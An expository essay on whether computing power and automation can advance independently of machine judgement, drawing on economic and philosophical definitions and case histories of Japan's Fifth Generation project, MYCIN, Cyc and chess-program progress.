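# Whether hardware and automation can advance separately from machine judgement

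## What is meant by judgement, automation and separable progress

Computers have grown faster throughout their history and have helped automate many tasks that people used to do. It is less clear how machine judgement has changed. Judgement here means a machine's ability to decide well what matters and what to do when nobody has specified the goal, the stakes or the situation in advance. Some forecasters expect judgement to improve more or less automatically as hardware does. Others expect hardware and automation to advance first, while judgement, creativity and dealings with people develop at their own pace or remain human work. Nine episodes between 1982 and 2026, from Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to today's software agents, offer evidence on this question. They are hard to interpret without agreed terms, because much of the dispute is between people who mean different things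 by "judgement" and "separate".

### Compute, automation and method

Compute is shorthand for computing power, the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a machine can do per second or over a whole job. A chip that does a trillion operations per second does about 86,000 trillion in a day.

Automation means that a machine does a whole task without a person, under stated conditions. For a driverless train, one of those conditions is a closed track. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) note in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that automated trains have been possible for some time because they run on tracks, whereas an automated car has to operate in a far more complex environment. They also use the spreadsheet to show how automating one task differs from automating a job. Spreadsheet software took over the bookkeeper's recalculation of figures and made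 accountants and analysts far more productive.

The method, or algorithm, is the procedure a program follows, as distinct from the machine it runs on. Programmers can write the rules by hand or have the program learn them from data. To detect card fraud, for example, a programmer might write the rule "If a card is used in two countries within an hour, refuse the payment." Alternatively, a program could learn the warning signs from a million past payments labelled honest or fraudulent. Hand-written rules dominated artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1960s and 1970s. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, programs built this way played chess well and guided factory robots in highly controlled settings, but by the 1980s it was clear that they could not deal with less controlled ones. Part of the trouble is that people often cannot state the rules they follow. Almost nobody could write down how they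 recognise a familiar face, for instance.

Programs that learn also use compute at two different times, during training and when they are run. Training a face recogniser may mean passing labelled photographs through it for weeks and adjusting its internal numbers. Running it means giving the finished program a new photograph and getting back a name. A claim that "more compute" improved a result is therefore incomplete if it leaves out whether the extra operations went into training or running.

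### Judgement as working out what outcomes are worth

Economists have given the narrowest definition of judgement, and the easiest to write down. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a decision maker picks the action x that gives the largest value of

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

where θ is the unknown state of the world, s is a signal such as a weather report, F(θ | s) is the probability of each state once the signal has arrived, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x in state θ. Textbooks usually treat u as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how the decision maker comes to know it, and they reserve the word "judgment" for the costly process of finding out. Prediction improves F. Judgement supplies u.

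*Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a book for general readers, gives the everyday example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The likelihood of rain is no help to someone who does not know how much she likes staying dry or hates carrying an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent and she rates the nuisance of carrying the umbrella at 1. If she rates getting wet at 5, the expected nuisance of going without is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so she should carry it. If she rates getting wet at only 2, the expected nuisance is 0.6, and she should leave it at home even though the forecast is the same.

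A better forecast does not necessarily lead two people to the same choice. Someone who considers getting wet five times as bad as carrying an umbrella should carry one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent, while someone who considers it twice as bad should do so only above 50 per cent. If the forecast is revised from 30 to 40 per cent, they still act differently. They act alike whenever the forecast is below 20 per cent or above 50, so a perfect forecast, which is always either 0 or 100 per cent, would lead both to carry the umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones. This agreement depends on both of them minding the rain more than the umbrella. Someone who considers getting wet only 0.8 times as bad as carrying the umbrella should never carry it, even when rain is certain. Prediction can therefore reduce the judgement a choice requires without removing the need for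 it.

Their formal model gives a starker version of the same result. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world, a safe action that always pays 6, and a risky action that pays either 10 or 0. In each state there is an even chance that the risky action pays 10, and the decision maker does not know which amount it pays until she has thought it through. (The figures are again invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.) With neither prediction nor judgement she plays safe and gets 6, because the risky action is worth only 5 on average. A perfect forecast of the state does not change this, because she still does not know what the risky action pays in that state. With judgement alone, if it takes her no time or effort, she takes the risk only when it pays 10 in both states, and her expected payoff is 7. With both prediction and judgement, it is 8.

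In this example, prediction has value only with judgement. But in the full model, where judgement takes time, improving judgement can lower the return to prediction. This happens when judgement is so quick that the decision maker would work out both states in advance anyway.

Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume, rather than prove, that only humans can judge, because AI had no way to work out what people value beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That reason reflected the technology of the late 2010s and is open to revision. If a program could learn from enough past choices to predict what a given person would prefer, a good part of judgement, in this sense, would become a matter of prediction.

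The economists explain how automation can spread without machines exercising judgement. In their words, "automation means that judgment can be encoded in machine behavior". Somebody decides beforehand what a vehicle should do in each kind of situation, and the vehicle only has to recognise which situation it is in. They also suggest, explicitly as speculation, that machines would handle common situations, because the best action is well known. Machines may also handle very rare ones, because nobody knows the best action and a default rule is easy to program. People would handle the situations in between. If that is right, the most complex tasks need not be the last to be automated.

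### Judgement as care for the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used "judgement" in a much fuller sense, to mean deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and leads to action appropriate to the situation. Its opposite is "reckoning", in which a system manipulates representations without understanding what they are about. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) explains reckoning with passages from Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith (2019) gave a short version of his argument in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American.

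Smith starts from the history of the field. Programs built on hand-written logic and programs that learn from data differ greatly, but both work on representations that arrive as input. The learning programs do better because the world does not come already divided into objects. In *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, his review of the book in the London Review of Books, Paul Taylor retells Smith's example of Georgian Bay in Ontario. On a map, the islands have crisp outlines. In an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to tell where an island ends or even how many there are. Dividing such a scene into islands takes intelligence, and the division depends on people's interests and projects. Smith calls this "registering" the world.

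Every scheme for registering the world leaves something out. A thinker therefore has to be able to notice when its scheme has failed and to give the world priority over its own picture of it. Smith imagines seeing a coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, because he knows that cups do not leap. He would look for the mistake, suspecting that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun.

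Smith's argument depends mostly on his next claim, that a system can hold its own picture to account in this way only if it cares whether the picture is right. It must face real stakes, meaning threats to which it is vulnerable. In a phrase Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, it must "give a damn". He argues that existing machines do not, and that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not produce general intelligence equal to a person's, because they add to the machines' reckoning without giving them any stakes.

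Smith denied only that more of AI's present ingredients would produce a genuinely intelligent machine. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, notes that Smith did not rule out such a machine and sympathised with materialist theories of mind. On Schrier's reading, the obstacle may be that AI lacks a body to suffer the consequences of its decisions.

The step from noticing errors to caring about them is also the least supported. Many devices detect faults in their own readings, and nobody thinks they care about those faults. Smith would answer that an engineer chose in advance which faults such a device looks for, and that an open-ended search for one's own mistakes is different. That may be true, but it doesn't show that only caring could drive such a search. Keer, a sympathetic reader, says she could not always tell whether she was reading a sketch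 of a specific mechanism or a placeholder for some future theory.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversational program ELIZA, had drawn a similar line four decades earlier in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's short guide to the book, which has the same title, he separated deciding, a computation that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which is a product of judgement and takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In the guide's summary, he concluded that artificial intelligence may be possible, but that people should never let computers make important decisions because computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Better performance alone would not answer this objection, because it does not rest on a forecast of poor performance.

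The most recent statement of the position is *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026), a talk by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for a symposium in Smith's honour. She quotes his 2019 remark that no approach to AI had begun to wrestle with what constructing judgement would involve, and adds that it "remains true today". She grants the progress since then, but counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, predictions of protein structure and fluent conversation as reckoning. She argues that language models receive the world ready-made in human writing and, in her own view, have no self for which anything is at stake. She also borrows an image from a 2021 paper by Deb Raji and others, which retells a children's story about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its last door is labelled "Everything Else" and opens onto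 the street. Mitchell says that however much an AI system has trained on, there is always something behind that door, and AI cannot yet deal with it reliably.

A sceptic can object that a requirement to care cannot be tested. If two machines behaved identically in every situation but only one cared about the world, no test of performance could tell them apart, so the requirement predicts no particular failure. Taylor makes a related point about chess, which a computer can play at a superhuman level with no concept of what chess is, or even that there is a world. The sceptic's suspicion also has some basis in history. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, recalls that feats of mental arithmetic were once seen as signs of genius, but no longer were when machines could do them. She considers Smith's ideal highly demanding even for people, who often fall short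 of it, and notes that he gives no criterion for telling which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning.

A defender has two answers, which conflict. The first is to deny that the two machines would ever behave identically, because caring affects behaviour. Smith's examples then become predictions. A machine without judgement will accept the leaping cup as a fact about cups. If it is told to copy a file to the memory stick in the drive, and somebody swaps in a stranger's stick at the last moment, it will copy the file to the stranger's stick. It will behave like the child in Smith's essay who lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" According to Taylor, Smith also claimed that driving safely in a city would require judgement. Taylor thought it at least possible that careful engineering could make a car safe enough without it.

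Engineers can patch any one of these failures, for instance by having the computer check the stick's serial number. The defender must therefore predict that new failures of the same sort will keep appearing, at a rate that more compute and data do not reduce. Results could refute that prediction. Mitchell's remark about the last door in the museum is a claim of the same kind.

The other answer is that judgement depends on accountability rather than performance. Schrier reads Smith as arguing that an agent with no stake in the outcome cannot answer for a decision, ethically or legally, however good the decision was. This is a serious position on who should be in charge of what, and it is close to Weizenbaum's. But it is compatible with any rate of technical progress, so it does not help a forecaster decide which future is more likely.

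### Judgement as performance on unfamiliar or underspecified tasks

To measure judgement, we need a definition based on behaviour. Schrier's summary of Smith describes much of intelligence as skilful action in "uncertain, underdefined environments". If we drop the requirement about inner commitment and keep the skilful action, we can define judgement as good performance on unfamiliar or underspecified tasks. An experimenter can give such tasks to both people and machines and compare the results.

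An unfamiliar task is different from an underspecified one. A puzzle that follows a rule the solver has never met is unfamiliar, but its goal may be clear and its answer either right or wrong. An instruction to tidy up the accounts before the auditors come is familiar but badly underspecified, because it omits the condition that no records be destroyed. In the economists' terms, the puzzle solver knows the payoffs but lacks experience of the situation, while the bookkeeper has the experience but must determine the payoffs. A machine could improve a great deal at one kind of task and very little at the other.

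Unfamiliar tasks are easier to score than underspecified ones, but it is hard to keep them unfamiliar. Once a test is public, developers can train on it or on similar problems, so a rising score may reflect practice. Testers respond by keeping problems secret or writing new ones, which helps with copied answers but less with practice on the general type of problem. Underspecified tasks can stay fresh for years, but graders have to decide what a good response would have been, and they bring their own view of what outcomes are worth. Forecasting questions partly avoid this problem because events settle the answer, but they test beliefs about the world more than decisions about what to do. Average scores can mislead for both kinds of task, because a system that does well on 99 tasks and disastrously on the hundredth may outscore a cautious person whom most employers would prefer.

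The performance definition is rough, and it cannot show whether a machine cares about anything. But unlike a list of skills supposed to be safe from machines, such as the creative and social skills that two Oxford researchers listed in 2013, it does not require deciding in advance which occupations will turn out to need judgement.

### Three senses of "separable"

People who say that hardware and judgement are separate may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

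*Separable in kind* means that calculation and judgement are different things, so no amount of calculation amounts to judgement. Smith held this about reckoning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took the opposite view. His *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round* (1986) placed no limit on people's eventual ability to understand humans well enough to put that understanding into a computer program.

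*Separable in growth* means that one can improve while the other stands still. A difference in kind does not establish this, since different kinds of things can grow together, as a child's height and vocabulary do for years. Separability may also hold in only one direction. For example, compute might grow for a decade without any gain in judgement, even if every gain in judgement required more compute first.

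Two kinds of progress are *separable in forecasting* if we can project one without forecasting the other. Someone who projects the number of driverless taxis from the falling price of sensors is assuming this, and will be wrong if the taxis' spread depends on how they handle a police officer waving them through a red light. Even if hardware and judgement have advanced independently so far, progress in hardware would depend on progress in judgement if machines with better judgement began to design chips or run research.

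Separability in growth is the sense that case histories can test most directly. Four observations matter.

| Observation | What it counts for or against |
|---|---|
| Compute rises a great deal and judgement does not improve | For: hardware can advance without judgement |
| Judgement improves while compute stays fixed | For: judgement can advance without more hardware |
| The method stays the same, compute rises and judgement improves with it | Against: growth in hardware brings judgement along |
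| Methods change, but judgement improves only once compute rises | Against: judgement has to wait for hardware |

Clean instances of improvement on fixed compute are rare, because compute and methods usually change together. A new method may also be scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage over the old one grows with the compute available. Such a method can look useless on a small machine and decisive on a large one, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain is due to the method. Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing compute win in the long run is partly about such methods. Fixed compute also has to include the compute used to run a program, so one that takes no more compute to train than its predecessor but runs ten times as long on each question does not count as an improvement on fixed compute.

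Automation can spread without better machine judgement when people simplify the machine's surroundings, as they do by laying track for a train, or when they work out the right responses beforehand and store them in the machine. A rise in automated work is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the conditions are as varied and unpredictable as they were when people did the work.

For each of the nine episodes, we examine what happened to compute, methods, the work machines did unaided, and performance on unfamiliar or underspecified tasks. Where a machine did well, we also ask who had worked out the payoffs. Where it did badly, we ask whether the failure was the kind Smith's examples would lead us to expect, and whether it persisted when the next machine had more compute.

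## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and Cyc's hand-written knowledge

In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project to build a computer that would reason as well as calculate. The name referred to the four generations of computers before it. A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project until 1993. The planners specified in advance how fast the machine should be and what it should be able to do, so the project is unusually good evidence on whether faster computers also gain new abilities.

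### A thousand processors running logic

The planners chose logic programming for the machine, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, it concludes that Moby is a mammal. The planners counted each such syllogism as one logical inference and measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979–1980* (1981) gives the speed of existing machines as roughly 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS and sets a target of 100 million to 1 billion. Much of the increase would come from about a thousand processors working at once.

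The committee was just as specific about what the finished system would do. It would translate between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, getting 90 per cent right and leaving the rest to human editors, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translation. It would answer questions in various professional fields, using at least 10,000 rules, and hold a natural spoken conversation. The committee also wanted computers that could learn and make associations, because these could clarify vague requests and acquire "new judgement facilities of their own". It added that such intelligent systems depended on great improvements in speed and memory.

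Koichi Furukawa, one of the Fifth Generation project's researchers, put its cost at about 54 billion yen over 11 years, according to Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million and puts the number of young engineers at around 100.

The hardware arrived late. A sceptic complained in the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the latest machine had 64 processors, where the Japanese had first announced 1,000. By the end of the project, according to Tärnlund in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the machines ran at about 100 million LIPS, which was the bottom of the target range and 1,000 to 10,000 times the speed of the machines of 1981. Tärnlund noted that these might not quite be the original LIPS. A likely reason is that the researchers had changed languages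 during the project. Their first language, Prolog, tries one rule and backs up to try another if the first fails. The parallel language that replaced it commits to the rule it picks, so a single step may do less work.

The project's computers became faster but did not gain the promised abilities. Furukawa called the new parallel language the most important achievement, and he listed applications in computer-aided design, theorem proving, genetics and legal reasoning. Kube-Dojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history, concludes that the project never produced the machine people had imagined, which would understand language, translate effortlessly and reason on a human scale. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987), the director of ICOT's research, was still presenting advanced translation as a typical use of the new technology.

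Some participants would object to judging the project this way. According to the same history, Fuchi denied that it was an AI project, and Tärnlund assessed it by its research plan rather than its wider vision. It did well by that measure. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credited it with a major scientific impact, though he also criticised its "apparently grandiose objectives" and said the programme was too rigid to change direction. But the committee had set numerical targets for translation and conversation in 1981, in the same document as the target for speed.

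A believer in hardware could more convincingly reply that the machines were still far too slow. The committee estimated that one inference took an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 instructions, so 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) is equivalent to 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. A single chip in a modern data centre does roughly a quadrillion simple operations per second. We cannot tell from the Fifth Generation project what its logic programs would have done with that much more power.

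### Good advice from a slow machine

In one narrow field, a program had already given expert advice on much slower computers. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to the case in hand. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, had several hundred such rules. One of them ran roughly as follows:

> If the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

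The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certain. If a second rule pointed to the same organism with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN removed 40 per cent of the remaining doubt:

0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

The program worked backwards from the question of what to prescribe. It searched for rules that would answer the question, then for rules that would determine whether those rules' conditions were met. When no rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it.

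Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same patients from the same written summaries. Each case had ten prescriptions, including MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 without knowing who had written which or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

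The raters found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, averaging 55.5, and the student scored 30. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, whereas two specialists each missed one. It led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered only ten cases, so it is safer to say that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues had not yet tried it on a working ward.

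This was good advice on questions where experts disagreed, and it can fairly be called a kind of judgement. But people had supplied most of that judgement. Doctors had examined the patients and decided what went into the summaries. Clinicians had supplied the rules, which reflected their view of how to weigh a missed infection against the side effects of an unnecessary drug. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the clinicians had worked out the payoffs beforehand and encoded them.

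MYCIN also assumed that it had been given a suitable patient. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a session from 1978, the opening message reads: "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." A doctor could enter answers about a healthy or dead patient without the program flagging the mistake. Each new subject also needed new rules. In an account relayed by Kahaner, an official at JIPDEC, the body behind the Fifth Generation plan, recalled that Japanese companies had begun trying out expert systems. The official said that observers doubted the technology would spread further because nobody had established how to develop such systems.

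### Writing common sense down

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their subject because they lacked common sense. He liked to say that a medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. The project started at MCC, an American research consortium that Warren counts among the foreign responses to the "threat" of the Fifth Generation.

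Cyc's staff wrote each piece of knowledge as a statement of logic, called an assertion. In slightly simplified notation, `(isa Fido Dog)` records that Fido is a dog, and `(genls Dog Mammal)` records that all dogs are mammals. A rule with variables connects the two by stating that if x is an A, and all As are Bs, then x is a B. Cyc can then infer that Fido is a mammal, although nobody typed that in. Lenat said in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat*, that this form is appealing because it lets a mechanical procedure reach the same conclusions that a person would reach from the same information.

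General rules greatly reduce the number of facts people must type into Cyc. About 50 million pairs can be formed from 10,000 kinds of animal and plant, and for nearly every pair Cyc needs the fact that nothing belongs to both kinds, such as that no mouse is a moose. A single rule supplies these facts by treating any two kinds as separate unless one is known to include the other.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, believes that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. If Lenat had been right, faster computers and better search methods should have helped a good deal. Cyc's engineers did improve the search. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that most systems of this type use a simpler logic to gain speed, while Cyc can reason in a very expressive one in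 real time.

Writing down the knowledge was the larger job. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. That is about $7 a rule and 15,000 rules per person-year.

Lenat meant his staff's work of writing knowledge by hand to be temporary. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's history on his prediction that this knowledge would prime a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. Lenat repeatedly said the breakthrough was near, but it never came.

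Cyc did attract paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among its users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company that marketed Cyc was helping the clinic automate its search for patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had "bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to return their names and its reasons for choosing each one. Although Cyc already held thirty years' worth of common-sense knowledge, the developers first had to add new medical knowledge and build a new interface, the kind of specialist work that every expert system requires.

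Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company has made matters worse. The criticism is fair. MYCIN's developers tested it against doctors in a blind comparison within a few years, and a similar test of Cyc's common sense would have been more useful than forecasts.

### Dreyfus's objection and Lenat's defence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting this sort of trouble since the 1960s. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that rules belong to the early stages of learning a skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and could not name the speed. On this view, a specialist asked for her rules can only give the ones she used as a beginner, so a program built from them may become competent but will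 not become expert.

The brothers backed this up with an experiment. They had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him about once a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players do not need to reason consciously through each move. But the experiment tested only one player, and it leaves open whether the brain follows rules that the player is unaware of.

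Lenat could avoid Dreyfus's psychological argument because he claimed only that logic could reach a person's conclusions, however the person reached them. Dreyfus's other argument is harder for him to avoid. Every practical rule holds only if nothing unusual is going on, and defining "unusual" takes more rules, which have exceptions of their own. People stop this regress by seeing what matters in a situation, and Dreyfus denied that anyone could write that ability down.

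Dreyfus's forecast about Cyc was very accurate. He expected its list of facts to keep growing without ever adding up to common sense, and it has not done so in forty years. MYCIN is more awkward for him, because a program made of written rules matched specialists on hard cases. Dreyfus could fairly answer that the people who wrote the case summaries had already decided what mattered. But he would then be conceding that rules can equal experts once somebody has defined the problem well, and a good deal of professional work arrives fairly well defined.

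Dreyfus's objection is much weaker against programs that learn. If experts act on a feel for cases built up from experience, a machine that adjusts itself to millions of cases might acquire something similar without anyone writing rules. Dreyfus doubted this too, arguing in the 1992 edition of his earlier book that a learning network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and bodies. That is a different argument, close to Smith's about caring, and the failure of written rules does not support it.

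Lenat defended hand-written knowledge to the end of his life. He argued that learning from reading requires already knowing a lot, so he put writing knowledge by hand first. In a 2023 paper, he and Gary Marcus compared Cyc with language models, whose answers are plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc's users can inspect every step of an argument and trace where each fact came from. The paper proposed combining the two to make a trustworthy system. This is a good argument for keeping logic where mistakes are serious and somebody has to answer for them, but the proposal is also a retreat from the original plan, in which Cyc would have learned to read by itself.

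More computing power would not have made that plan work either. A faster machine can reach the conclusions that follow from its rules sooner, and can pursue longer chains of them, but it cannot reach a conclusion that does not follow from them. If nobody has written down that a patient might prefer a weaker drug to a week in hospital, a billion inferences per second will not supply that fact. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about a millionfold during Cyc's four decades, while Cyc's knowledge grew only as fast as people could write rules, at about 60 per person per working day. In both projects, computing power grew without a matching improvement in judgement because neither had a method for using the extra power to improve judgement. Such methods came later, when game programs learned from data to evaluate positions and language models learned from large amounts of text.

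## Chess and Go

Faster computers made chess programs play better, though they could not improve Cyc's common sense. The rules of chess determine everything that makes a position good or bad, so a machine that examines more continuations finds more of what matters. Progress in chess and Go is also unusually easy to measure because both games have ratings going back decades. But the games are limited as evidence because the goal is always to win. They can test judgement in unfamiliar positions but not the ability to work out what somebody wants.

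### Looking ahead and sizing up

A chess program does two jobs, search and evaluation. Search means looking ahead through the moves each side could make. Evaluation means estimating how good a position is without looking further ahead, for instance by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5.

Suppose a program playing White has two moves, and Black has two replies to each. After the first move, one reply leaves White three pawns ahead and the other leaves White five behind. After the second move, the replies leave White one pawn ahead or level. The program assumes Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it scores the first move at −5 and the second at 0, and plays the second. A deeper search repeats this reasoning at every level, with each side choosing what is best for itself.

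The number of positions grows exponentially with depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with 10 possible moves a turn, which has 10⁴ = 10,000 positions to evaluate after four turns and 10⁶ = 1,000,000 after six. Alpha-beta pruning lets programs skip many of them. If the program above starts with the second of White's two moves, it finds that White can at least keep the game level. Once it finds a reply to the other move that leaves White five pawns down, it can reject that move without examining the remaining reply. Pruning can cut the million positions to about 2,000 if the program tries the best moves first. The growth is still exponential, so each extra turn of depth requires several times as much computing.

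Search and evaluation can partly replace each other. A program with a perfect evaluation would need to look only one move ahead, and a program that could search every game to its end would need no evaluation. Evaluation looks more like judgement, since it means assessing a position without working out its consequences.

The Elo scale measures playing strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, her expected score per game is

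E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Thompson and colleagues put the program Stockfish at 3547 in 2021, which was 665 points above 2882, the highest rating any person had reached (Magnus Carlsen, in 2014). Since 10^(−665/400) is about 0.022, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen at his best would be 1/1.022, or about 98 per cent. The figure is rough, because Stockfish earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people. By April 2026 Stockfish's rating was 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

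### Deep Blue

Alan Turing devised a chess program before any computer could run it. He worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes to look two moves ahead. In 1982 Ken Thompson, who had built the chess computer Belle, published evidence that faster machines reliably played better chess. The World Computer Chess Championship set no limit on hardware, and its winners moved from mainframes to supercomputers and custom-built chips, according to the tournament report *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*.

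IBM's Deep Blue was the high point of that race. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers had estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add about 200 Elo points. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

Deep Blue's chips scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as an exposed king or a rook on an open file. The engineers set most of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters, so people supplied the expertise, as they had for MYCIN. But the extra speed helped Deep Blue far more than it would have helped MYCIN. Deep Blue applied its fairly crude evaluation at the end of billions of lines of play, and this let it play better chess than any of the grandmasters who had advised the engineers.

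### How much was the hardware?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure what computing power had contributed. They fitted a straight line between Elo rating and the logarithm of computing power for 31 observations of chess programs, drawn from a history covering 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, enough to raise a program's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 80 per cent. Computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. For Go, 104 observations since 1990 gave almost the same slope, 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation.

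Better methods account for more of the progress in chess when programs are tested on computers from other eras. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have played on an old computer. Stockfish 8 used a hand-written evaluation. Hippke limited how many positions it could examine, played it against slower versions of itself and older programs, and used old speed tests to match those limits to real machines. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. The 100 MHz 486, a common desktop processor from 1994, ran about 70 million.

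With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten the world chess champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke calls this a *hardware overhang*, meaning that enough compute is available but the methods to exploit it are missing. He estimated that the overhang in chess was, at its widest, two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

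The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and he gave it a constant amount of memory, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. Second, modern programs contain knowledge gained with modern computers. Stockfish's developers choose between versions by having them play thousands of games against each other, which few programmers could have afforded in 1994. Somebody with a 1994 desktop might therefore not have been able to develop Stockfish 8, even though the program would have run on it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) wanted experimenters to exclude knowledge gained with modern computers, or at least measure its influence.

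Hippke then tried the reverse swap, giving an old program more compute, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors had become about eight times faster over the same period. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, or 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 per cent of progress in computer chess. The tests used games of 30 seconds or less and covered only eight years of progress.

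Even that share may be too high. Ratings from games on equal machines measure only the improvement in the program, so the gain from faster hardware should be added to them. Total progress would then be 189 + 379 = 568 points or 189 + 631 = 820, and compute would have contributed about 33 or 23 per cent. But Stockfish 13 also included a small neural network for evaluating positions, which the swap counts as a better method even though its developers had used compute to train it.

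### Why the answers differ

The regression attributes improvements to compute even if they only happened at the same time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that computers became ten times faster every decade, which added 150 Elo points, and that better methods added another 90. A line fitted to these data would attribute the whole rise of 240 points a decade to speed, which would appear to explain 100 per cent of the variation. Running the new program on the old computer would show that 90 of the points came from the program.

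In 2008, the top rating on the Swedish computer chess list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to the testers moving some programs to a faster computer and to a much stronger program, Rybka 3, taking the lead. It is impossible to separate the two effects using that list alone, but other lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a large jump.

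Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use it. In a stricter test, they compared changes in ratings with changes in computing power. The Go figure held up fairly well, falling to 209 points. The chess figure fell to 93, and computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation. This test may be too strict, since programmers take time to exploit new machines, and the chess estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be from about 0 to 200. Their measure of computing power in chess, positions examined per second, is also awkward because it rises when somebody writes more efficient code for the same chip.

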